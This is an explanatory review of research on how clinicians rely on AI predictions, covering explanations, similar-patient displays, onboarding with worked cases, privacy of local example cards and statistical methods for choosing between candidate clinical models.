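Past patients can also be used to explain a single new prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested this with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). The participants estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They judged 65 images without the model's help, then again at least a day later with its estimate, and a third time with both the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images, called prototypes, and the explanation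 showed the parts that matched.

The participants' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanations. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 days could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Six participants became more accurate with the explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who benefited tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped, so they seem to have been somewhat aware of the benefit.

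For some participants, the explanations mainly changed how often they followed the model. One person's agreement with it rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was much more accurate than the participants, following it more often usually reduced their error, whether or not they could tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

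Nicolson and colleagues measured that ability separately. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them. The difference was not significant, though participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations.

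The study was small, and the task was unfamiliar because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging fetal age by eye. Everyone also saw the same images and went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The participants' complaints are still useful to anyone designing a card. One found that the explanations pointed to different parts of the skull in the two images. Another could not understand why some of the matching images came from fetuses of a very different age. The model's measure of similarity differed from the participants' own, so a card that presents two patients as similar should name what they share in clinical terms, such as "both on dialysis, both falling slowly from a normal pressure".

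### Showing similar patients beside a new prediction

Two earlier studies tested other ways of showing past patients alongside a new one. The first, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), describes a display for a model that sorts single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram into four types. The model represents each heartbeat as 32 numbers, and the software finds the new heartbeat's nearest neighbours, the 50 training heartbeats with the closest numbers. A bar chart shows how many neighbours belong to each type, and the user can overlay their traces. If the traces differ widely or the types are mixed, the prediction is less reliable. The user can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the new heartbeat to see whether its neighbours change.

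Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three displays, each with 12 heartbeats, four of which the model got wrong. The comparison display showed the model's prediction and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the trace that most influenced the prediction.

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the trace | 64% | 73% |
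| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Nearest neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With nearest neighbours, participants accepted far fewer wrong predictions and no fewer correct ones, which is what calibrating trust should achieve. They often withheld judgement and asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the prediction. The editor did not further reduce acceptance of wrong predictions, though ten participants used it to test ideas about how the model worked. Each display had only 56 decisions about wrong predictions, and the researchers did not report a significance test for the difference.

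The display worked less well for rare heartbeats. One abnormal type made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the software often couldn't find 50 good matches. The poor matches confused participants, who didn't realize that the model had seen too few examples. The model was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% on this type. Printing its accuracy on this type and the number of training examples beside the matches, as on the example card, might have helped.

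The second study used a simpler method. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis and four other X-rays on which physicians had confirmed that same diagnosis. The physicians then had to judge whether the new X-ray resembled the four. Each of 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each type of help. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about two-thirds of them. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

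| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and heat map | Diagnosis and four X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| AI wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% for their method, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy works out at about 55% with the four images, 52% with either of the other kinds of AI help and 38% without AI. Each figure in the table has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, so the method's small lead over the other kinds of AI help may be due to chance.

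The four X-rays did not help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. One likely reason is that the software always retrieves images of the diagnosis the AI proposed. If the AI is wrong, the physician sees four clear pictures of the wrong disease and nothing that suggests another. Nearest neighbours, by contrast, can belong to several types, so any disagreement among them is visible. The X-rays that the AI misdiagnosed were also very hard, since physicians got only 24% of them right without AI. The study therefore can't show how often a wrong AI diagnosis led physicians to change a correct answer.

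Neither display shows how the model performed on the retrieved patients. For a blood-pressure forecast, a hospital could show each of these patients on a small card with the forecast, the treatment and the outcome. A doctor would then see, for example, that the model raised an alarm for seven of the ten most similar patients and that the pressure fell in only two of those seven.

Similar patients are harder to find than similar heartbeats. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, in which clinicians reviewed three similar past patients for each of 25 children in intensive care. They rated the matches' usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. In a separate check, the closest match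 had the same category of hospital stay, short or long, only 48% of the time. Even the most similar patient on record may be too different to teach a clinician anything.

### Adding the reasons for a forecast

Many clinicians also want to know which measurements led to a forecast. The intensive-care clinicians who saw INSIGHTS summaries asked for this, and all five clinicians in the cardiac-arrest interviews wanted to know which data had changed the risk. Eini Porat and colleagues suggest using their method to pick patients and other software to explain the forecasts for those patients. On a card, an explanation might show why the model failed. If the false alarm depended almost entirely on the downward slope of the pressure, the reader could learn to be wary of alarms during slow, shallow falls.

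The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in some studies and lowered it or made no difference in others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But it also links over-reliance in a few studies to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

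The heartbeat study shows how an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. With the highlighted traces, participants agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct answer, then persuaded themselves against it. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features of the trace that seemed to justify the model's answer.

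McCradden's team deliberately made two of their seven displays contradict each other about how much trisomy 18 affected the baby's risk, and many participants did not notice. When an explanation conflicted with what participants knew, some assumed that the model had information they lacked, while others rejected the explanation or began to doubt the model. Neither seniority nor knowledge of machine learning clearly predicted how a participant would react. Participants were also unsure whether a highlighted feature counted towards the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure, and they often chose the interpretation that fitted their medical knowledge.

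An explanation is probably safer on an example card than beside a live forecast, because clinicians reading the card can find out what happened to the patient. By seeing a plausible explanation for a forecast that turned out wrong, they could learn that a good explanation does not make a forecast correct. For this to work, the hospital would have to print explanations on cards where the forecast was wrong as well as those where it was right, and say in words whether each factor raised or lowered the risk, such as "the falling pressure raised the risk". The idea is reasonable but untested, and a hospital that wants short cards could leave explanations out.

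### Patients whom colleagues recognise

Local examples carry a privacy risk that examples from a public database mostly avoid. Staff who treated a patient can recognize them from a card even without the name and record number. Suppose a hospital has had 52 dialysis patients in intensive care. About half are women, perhaps a fifth of those are in their sixties, and a fifth of that group may have had recent abdominal surgery. A card that describes a woman in her sixties with recent abdominal surgery would then match about one of the 52 patients.

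Rare conditions make patients even easier to recognize. Rigny and colleagues used 1,522 cases from a single hospital, and their list of patients whom clinicians misjudged includes one child with Ebstein's anomaly, a rare heart defect, and one with Marfan syndrome. A nurse on the ward might identify these children from a diagnosis and an operation, especially if a card added the child's age and the date, although readers elsewhere could not.

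The simplest way to protect a patient's privacy is to print only what the reader needs to judge the forecast. The card can give times relative to the alarm ("30 minutes before") instead of dates and hours. It can leave out age, sex and diagnosis unless they define the subgroup or explain the failure. Analysts should be careful about changing details to disguise a patient. If age is a model input, for example, the model might not have made the same forecast for a patient of the false age. An entirely invented patient is safe to show but provides no evidence of how the model performs.

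Cards can expose staff as well. If a card shows that a patient's pressure stayed at 50 for twenty minutes without treatment, colleagues may work out who was on duty. The hospital should avoid cases under complaint or investigation, and ask someone who worked on the unit at the time to check whether each card is recognisable. Local law determines whether the hospital also needs consent or formal approval, so its privacy office should decide before anyone circulates the cards.

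Displays that retrieve similar patients automatically are harder to control, because nobody reviews the matches before a clinician sees them. A full history reveals far more about a person than a single heartbeat does. A hospital could limit the search to patients whose cards it has already checked, but the matches would be poorer.

Clinicians want evidence about "my patients", which makes privacy harder to protect because the most relevant examples are also the easiest to recognise. A hospital can partly avoid this by taking the model's track record from the reader's own unit and the individual examples from other units or a partner hospital that uses the same model. A track record such as "48 of 160 alarms were correct" does not reveal who any patient is.

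## Teaching clinicians with worked cases before they use a model

Onboarding is a teaching session that clinicians attend before they use a model on patients. A hospital that has made a set of example cards can use them in this session, covering part of each card until the clinician has answered. If she reads the whole card at once, she sees the forecast and the outcome together. A false alarm is easy to spot once she knows it was false, so she does not find out whether she would have spotted it herself.

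Suppose the card shows a dialysis patient whose blood pressure has drifted from 80 to 71. The clinician writes down whether it will fall below 65 in the next fifteen minutes. She then sees the model's forecast of 62% and may change her answer. After that, she turns the card over and learns that the pressure stopped at 68. She can then compare her own judgement with the model's forecast, which she needs to do because a model that is right 80% of the time is little help with patients she judges correctly 90% of the time.

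Practice with outcomes is not enough on its own, since most physicians in Vinas's experiments never learned that the labels were useless. A teacher can tell clinicians whether each forecast was right and show the most informative cases side by side.

### Choosing cases for an imagined learner

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) bases a teaching method on a simple theory of how people decide whether to rely on a model. A person starts with a habit, such as deferring to the model whenever she feels unsure. As she sees cases, she remembers what she should have done in each. For a new case, she looks for remembered cases that resemble it. If none is close enough, she follows her habit. Otherwise she does what was right in most of the similar cases, giving more weight to the closer ones.

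For example, a new patient might resemble three patients the clinician remembers, with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. She learned to follow the model from the closest patient and to use her own judgement from the other two. The similarities add up to 1.3 for her own judgement and 0.9 for the model, so she uses her own judgement even though the most similar case favours the model.

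The method gives every past case a deferral label for who should decide. If the person is at least as likely to be wrong as the model, she should rely on the model, and otherwise she should decide for herself. For example, if doctors misjudge 5% of a certain kind of patient and the model misjudges 10%, the doctors should decide, even though the model does well on these patients.

Software then picks the teaching cases by simulating the learner. It starts with no cases and calculates how many errors the learner would make across all past patients. It then tries adding each case, together with a neighbourhood of similar patients to whom the lesson should apply, and keeps the combination that prevents the most errors. It repeats this until the set is full. INSIGHTS instead picks examples for their importance and diversity.

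Adding cases one at a time may miss the best possible set, but Mozannar's team proved a limit on how much worse the result can be:

errors after teaching ≤ 0.63 × (errors with the best set) + 0.37 × (errors with no teaching)

Suppose a doctor would make 50 errors without teaching and 30 after seeing the best possible ten cases. With the ten cases the software chooses, she would make at most 37 errors, avoiding at least 13 of the 20 that the best cases would prevent.

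This guarantee assumes that the learner never overgeneralises from a case. Every past patient in the neighbourhood of a remembered case must have the same deferral label as that case. A doctor who sees one false alarm in a dialysis patient and then ignores all dialysis alarms breaks this assumption, because some of those alarms are correct. The proof therefore applies to an ideal learner, so a hospital still has to find out how its own staff generalise.

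The software also needs data on how often people err without the model. In one set of simulations, learners who had seen 30 cases fell 6.4 percentage points short of ideal decisions when the software had this data, and 13.5 points short when it did not. Learners who had no teaching fell 16.7 points short. A hospital could collect the data by asking a few clinicians to judge the cards with the forecasts covered.

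Teaching each case takes four stages. The learner first answers the case herself or hands it to the model. She then sees the correct answer, the model's answer and the deferral label. Next, she sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the neighbourhood and one just outside it, with a short description of what the cases inside have in common. For the dialysis patient, the two cases might be another slow fall, where the alarm was also false, and a slightly steeper fall, where it was correct. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words for which patients the lesson covers and what she should do.

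### What 150 crowd workers learned

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could press a button to let a simulated AI answer instead. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as soccer, politics and music, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

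One group of 50 worked through nine teaching cases in the four stages. Another 50 learned from cases the researchers selected with LIME, the approach behind SP-LIME; they answered nine cases, looked at nine more, and saw no contrasting cases. The last 50 had no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

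| | Four-stage teaching | LIME teaching | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 68 | 57 | 58 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 51 | 48 | 58 |

The four-stage group did better than the untaught group on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they left to the AI, so the two groups' overall scores were about the same. The four-stage group had apparently learned when to answer for themselves but not when to let the AI answer.

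However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the taught groups, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it. The researchers hid it from the taught groups so that they would have to rely on what they had learned. Untaught participants could therefore reject an answer that looked wrong, or use one that matched their own to save time. Without an untaught group that also couldn't see the AI's answers, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the teaching.

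In the four-stage group, 25 of 50 participants wrote accurate rules about the AI's strengths, such as that it was good at questions about musicians, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Of the other 25 in the four-stage group, 14 wrote about the wrong feature or made the rule too broad ("AI is good at people") or too narrow, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Participants with accurate rules scored about nine points higher overall than the rest. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, because careful people may both write better rules and answer better. Even participants with accurate rules often failed to follow them when handing questions to the AI.

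No clinicians took part, and the AI's errors followed a much simpler pattern than those of a clinical model. If an AI is always wrong about soccer, one example is enough to show it. But if 30% of a model's alarms about dialysis patients are correct, a clinician learns almost nothing from one false alarm. Along with the cases, she needs to know how many alarms were correct and how many were false.

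### Real models and ready-made rules

Half the participants could not work out the rule, which suggests telling participants the rule directly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with real AI models in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. After each teaching case, participants read a description of the group it belonged to and saw how accurate people and the AI were on that group. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

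In the first task, members of the public looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. Participants who went through the full onboarding were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had the AI's help but no teaching. A third group answered practice cases and received feedback, but saw no descriptions. They were right 80.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no teaching. Their cases were also chosen by a different method, so the result is only weak evidence that the descriptions matter.

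In the second task, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, onboarding had no effect. Participants got 74% right with it and 75% without. The AI was far more accurate than people at this task (73% against 53%), so participants had few good reasons to overrule it. Its written explanations also often made its uncertainty clear. In the traffic-light task, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so choosing between them mattered more.

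Ready-made descriptions can also mislead. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a study of people learning where a language model fails, found that teaching helped participants anticipate failures in 10 subjects but made them worse at it in 4. One difficulty was deciding whether a new question fitted a description. A rule about "unstable patients" would cause the same difficulty on a ward, because two nurses could disagree about which patients it covers.

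### Radiologists who saw their own results

A simpler kind of teaching is to tell clinicians how well they and the model did on earlier cases. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight radiologists, who looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first session, each read 75 scans alone, saw the AI's answer and the area it had marked, and then gave a final answer.

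At least a month later, the radiologists returned for a second session. It began with a page showing their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. The page also showed how many times they had changed their minds and how often this had been a mistake. They had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. They then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first session, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

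The radiologists showed strong under-reliance on the AI in the first session. They initially disagreed with it in 181 of 600 readings, and the AI was right in 109 of these. They switched to its correct answer in only 29 of those 109 readings, a relative AI reliance of 27%. They had been right in the other 72 disagreements and kept their answer in 64 of them, a relative self-reliance of 89%.

The feedback did little to change this. Final agreement with the AI rose from 75.5% of readings to 78.4%. The table shows accuracy on the 50 scans that appeared in both sessions.

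| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
| Radiologists with AI, first session | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, second session | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The difference between the two sessions was not significant. The second session added both the feedback and the early view of the AI's answer, so the study can't separate their effects. The radiologists rated their trust in the AI lower after the second session (an average of 2.5 out of 5, against 3), even though they followed it slightly more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists system performance feedback among the factors that influence trust calibration, but in this study, feedback given as overall totals was not enough to calibrate trust.

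One likely reason is that the radiologists could not learn from the totals when to change their minds. In the first session, when they stuck with a finding of cancer after the AI had found none, they were right only 16 times out of 79. When they stuck with a finding of no cancer after the AI had found one, they were right 48 times out of 65. The second session followed the same pattern, with 15 correct out of 101 and 46 out of 72. A feedback page could have shown each radiologist this difference. Even knowing how many unnecessary biopsies it took to find one more cancer, some might still have chosen to order them.

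The radiologists said that the AI did poorly in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. A teacher could check this against the records and, if they are right, build a lesson around it.

### What clinicians ask at a first meeting

Clinicians were asking for this kind of detail before any of these experiments. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a single prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its medical point of view, such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

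*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the training materials the team later wrote to answer these questions. Pathologists found standard accuracy figures of little use because they could not turn them into decisions. They wanted figures that started from their own opinion, such as how often a pathologist who puts a cancer in grade group 2 is grading it too high. The developers had not measured pathologists' weaknesses by type of case, so they had to do a new analysis.

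The materials advised pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer was grade group 1 or the more serious group 2 to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was group 1, because pathologists tended to grade these cases too high. The materials also warned about AI errors that no human would make, such as marking half of a single gland as cancer and the other half as healthy.

Twenty pathologists studied the materials and received a short reminder in each of the eight weeks they reviewed slides. Of the 17 who answered questions afterwards, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups. With the AI's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without the AI, the two groups were about equal, at 71% and 69%. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and everyone had received the same materials, so it can't show that the advice caused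 the difference. It does suggest that a hospital should teach one or two rules and repeat them, since about half of these specialists didn't mention the main one even with weekly reminders.

### Training in recent clinical studies

Recent studies have included training without testing its effect. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 mammogram readers watched a 10-minute video and received 100 past cases showing the AI's decision and the correct answer. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics worked through a sample case and were warned that the AI could make mistakes. All participants in both studies received the training, so neither study can show whether it improved their decisions.

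*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, advises hospitals to train clinicians to assess the patient before they look at the AI's output, and to include simulations in which that output is deliberately wrong. Nobody has yet turned these recommendations into a tested programme. No published trial seems to have compared the later decisions of clinicians who learned from selected patient examples with those of clinicians who did not. The session below therefore combines parts that have some support elsewhere, and a hospital should treat it as a first draft.

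### A 30-minute session for the blood-pressure model

The session uses the ten cards described earlier, with eight alarms, four of them from dialysis patients, and two missed falls. The teacher needs six more patient cases for a test at the end.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | The teacher explains what the model forecasts, which information it lacks and when it sounds an alarm, then shows its record: 48 of 160 alarms correct in dialysis patients, 330 of 600 in others. |
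| 4–18 | Clinicians work through the ten cards. For each, they write an answer, see the forecast, write a final answer and turn the card over. |
| 18–22 | The teacher puts correct and false alarms side by side. Each clinician writes one rule, then compares it with the rule that the hospital's analysis supports. |
| 22–28 | Clinicians judge six new patients, again before and after seeing the forecast, with no feedback. |
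| 28–30 | The teacher gives the answers and hands out the rule on a pocket card. |

The rule should name the patients, the model's output and the action. If the hospital's records confirm the pattern, the rule might be: "When the model raises an alarm for a dialysis patient whose blood pressure is falling slowly, check the patient and the machine's fluid removal before starting treatment." This is safer than telling staff to ignore the alarm, because some of these alarms are correct.

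A pocket card may work better than a reminder beside every forecast. In the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues also tried labeling each AI answer with a recommendation to use or ignore it. Participants who had both the onboarding and these recommendations were right 79.9% of the time, no better than with onboarding alone, and spent longer on each photograph.

Clinicians should write their answers privately, so that junior staff do not copy senior colleagues. The teacher should also look at trainees' results separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

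Six test patients are too few to judge one clinician, since someone tossing a coin would have an 11% chance of getting at least five right. With 20 clinicians, the teacher has 120 answers and can see which cards mislead people.

### Signs that the session is failing

Clinicians' written rules show when they have learned too broad a lesson. After two false alarms, a clinician might write "Don't trust it on dialysis patients", but a unit that ignored all 160 dialysis alarms would lose 48 correct warnings. The test should include a dialysis patient with a steep fall and a correct alarm. If many clinicians overrule that alarm, the teacher should add a contrasting pair of cases to the session, one with a slow fall and one with a steep fall. Rules can also be too narrow. A clinician who writes about "dialysis patients whose pressure starts at 80" has memorised a card and will rarely meet a patient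 who fits it.

A single vivid failure can damage clinicians' trust in the model for every kind of patient. If one card shows a missed fall to 40 and a cardiac arrest, clinicians may start to overrule correct alarms about surgical patients, for whom the model does much better. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites a study of medical and legal situations in which people judged an AI's errors more harshly than human ones. The teacher can check for this by comparing how often clinicians followed correct alarms before and after they saw the card. If the rate drops, the hospital should replace the card with a more ordinary miss, unless the dramatic one is typical of the model's errors.

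The first cases clinicians see may also influence their trust too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group saw the errors first, so the experiment can't show how much of this over-reliance came from the early correct suggestions. But a teacher who starts with a series of correct predictions to gain clinicians' trust could create the same conditions.

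The hospital can test for an order effect by giving half the staff the cards in one order and the other half the same cards in reverse. If those who saw successes first follow more of the wrong forecasts in the final test, the order is probably influencing them. Starting with a correct alarm and a false alarm that look alike, then mixing successes and failures, should make an order effect less likely.

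## Choosing between candidate models

A hospital that wants to forecast blood pressure may have several models to choose from, such as two vendors' products and one its own analysts built. One clinician who saw INSIGHTS summaries specifically mentioned using them to choose between models, but a handful of patients is a poor basis for ranking models. The hospital should first rule out models by measuring their performance on its own patients, because a model that performed well elsewhere may not do so there. It can then use patient examples to compare the remaining models.

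*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) gives a reason for this order. Clinicians are more willing to try a model whose outputs fit their own reasoning, but a hospital needs evidence of how the model performs on different groups of patients before putting it into use. Patient examples help mainly with clinicians' willingness to try a model.

### Three checks before any examples

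Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the event than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve. Suppose a model gave risks of 60% and 30% to two patients whose blood pressure later fell, and risks of 50%, 20% and 10% to three patients who stayed stable. There are six ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second, and the patient whose pressure fell had the higher risk in five of them, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. A hospital can drop a model whose area is close to 0.5, because it ranks patients no better than chance.

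Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. If the model had halved all five risks, the area would still be 0.83. When a model predicts a 30% risk for patients whose true risk is 15%, analysts can often correct this by rescaling the predictions. They should therefore rescale each candidate on one group of local patients and check it on another before rejecting it. Kelly recommends checking calibration in each subgroup too, since a model that overestimates risk for dialysis patients and underestimates it for everyone else can look well calibrated overall.

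Net benefit measures whether a model's correct alarms are worth its false ones. It takes the exchange rate between them from the decision threshold. A team that acts at a risk of 20% accepts four needless responses for every useful one, so each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correct one:

net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)) ÷ number of patients

Suppose blood pressure falls in 10 of 100 patients. One model raises alarms for 8 of the 10 and for 16 stable patients. Its net benefit is (8 − 16/4) ÷ 100 = 0.04, the same as detecting four blood pressure falls per 100 patients with no false alarms. A second model raises alarms for 6 of the 10 and for 4 stable patients, so its net benefit is 0.05. A monitor that never sounds scores zero, and one that sounds for every patient scores −0.125. As with the dialysis alarms, choosing by accuracy would favour the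 silent monitor over the first model (90% against 82%).

The better model at a threshold of 20% may be the worse one at 5%, so analysts should repeat the calculation for every threshold that staff might reasonably choose. Plotting the results gives a decision curve. The hospital can drop a model if, across that range, it does no better than alerting for no patients or for every patient, or if another model is clearly better.

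It should write these rules down before it sees any results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice about AI software that grades other systems' clinical notes. The paper recommends setting the acceptance criteria in advance and directly comparing two versions on a sealed set of cases not used in development. It also warns that the set stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

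### Counting the patients on whom two models differ

Suppose models A and B pass these checks, and the hospital runs both on the same 1,000 patients, getting one forecast per patient from each. A is right on 880 patients and B on 840.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 790 | 90 | 880 |
| A wrong | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Only the 140 discordant patients, on whom one model is right and the other wrong, can show which model is more accurate. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right on about 70 of them. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this situation, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

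(90 − 50)² ÷ (90 + 50) = 11.4

If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would arise about once in 1,000 comparisons, so A is almost certainly more accurate on patients like these. Its lead is 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 6.3).

The test has little power to distinguish two models when there are few discordant patients. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, had doctors grade seven AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on 32 difficult patient cases. The best system passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5. These two systems differed on 11 cases, which split 7 to 4. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time (p = 0.55), so the results do not support ranking one above the other.

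Now suppose that instead of counting, the hospital looks at six of its 1,000 patients, chosen at random. About 40% of such sets contain no discordant patient (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40), so the two models look equally good. A does better in about 35% of sets and B in 17%. The other 48% are ties, including the 40% with no discordant patient. If the hospital chose the model with more correct forecasts and tossed a coin after a tie, it would pick A only 59% of the time.

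Choosing six discordant patients on purpose would guarantee that the models look different, but the analyst would then decide how many cards favour each model. Three cards for each would hide A's lead completely. Clinicians can learn from examples which kinds of error differ between two models, but they need counts to know how often each kind occurs.

Models that make the same number of errors can also make very different kinds of errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which two AI graders check 100 clinical notes for a missing emergency instruction. Each grader agrees with clinicians on 95 notes, but one misses all five notes that lack the instruction, while the other catches all five and raises five false alarms. A single example of each grader's errors would show a clinician why the choice between them matters.

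### Building a comparison set

Analysts start building a comparison set by dividing the wrong forecasts by type. Suppose blood pressure fell in 200 of the 1,000 patients, and the errors were as follows.

| | Missed falls | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Only B wrong | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |

In total, A missed 70 falls and raised 50 false alarms, while B missed 40 falls and raised 120 false alarms. A set of ten cards could include two patients from each of the four groups where the models disagreed, plus one fall that both missed and one false alarm that both raised. Each card would show both forecasts on the same blood-pressure graph and state how many patients it represents. For example, each of the two cards for false alarms that only B raised would stand for 40 patients, and each of the two for falls that only B missed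 would stand for 5. The set should also state that both models were right on 790 other patients, because eight of the ten cards show a disagreement but the models disagree on only 14% of patients.

Within each group, analysts can choose patients at random or use the distance rule from INSIGHTS to avoid near-duplicates. They should prefer patients whose two forecasts are far apart. If the alarm threshold is 40%, a patient with forecasts of 39% and 41% is discordant, but clinicians would learn almost nothing from the card. Analysts should still include such patients in the count.

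The cards should not name the vendors, and half the readers should see the two models in reverse order. Two cards may share a feature by chance, so if several readers notice that model A misses falls in dialysis patients, analysts can check this against all 140 discordant patients and then against new ones.

### A few grave errors against many mild ones

A misses 30 more falls than B, but B raises 70 more false alarms, so A is more accurate overall. B is still the better choice if a missed fall does more harm than about 2.3 false alarms (70 ÷ 30). At a threshold of 20%, a missed fall counts as much as four false alarms, so B has the higher net benefit (0.130 against 0.118).

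Net benefit treats all missed falls as equally harmful, but a one-minute dip to 63 is much less dangerous than twenty minutes at 45. Clinicians can grade severity in the patients on whom the models disagree, without seeing either forecast. Suppose they judge as severe 6 of the 40 falls that only A missed and 1 of the 10 that only B missed. The hospital might count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, a mild missed fall as 2 and a severe one as 20.

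Harm from A's own errors: (6 × 20) + (34 × 2) + (10 × 1) = 198

Harm from B's own errors: (1 × 20) + (9 × 2) + (80 × 1) = 118

The errors that both models made add the same amount to each side, so the calculation can leave them out.

Staff will probably disagree about whether a grave missed fall deserves a weight of 20, so it is more useful to tell them how low that weight can go before the choice of model changes. With the other weights fixed, B does less harm as long as a grave missed fall counts for more than four false alarms, and most clinicians could probably accept that weighting. The hospital should choose its weights before anyone knows which model would come out ahead.

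There were few grave errors, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The hospital should therefore look for more grave falls in older records before it relies on this difference. Grading all 140 discordant patients also makes it less likely that one memorable card will determine which model is chosen.

### An early experiment in choosing by example

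The 2016 SP-LIME experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* was an early test of whether selected examples help people choose between models. Its two classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The researchers trained one on the original posts and the other after removing many words that were useful only in that collection. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

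| | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

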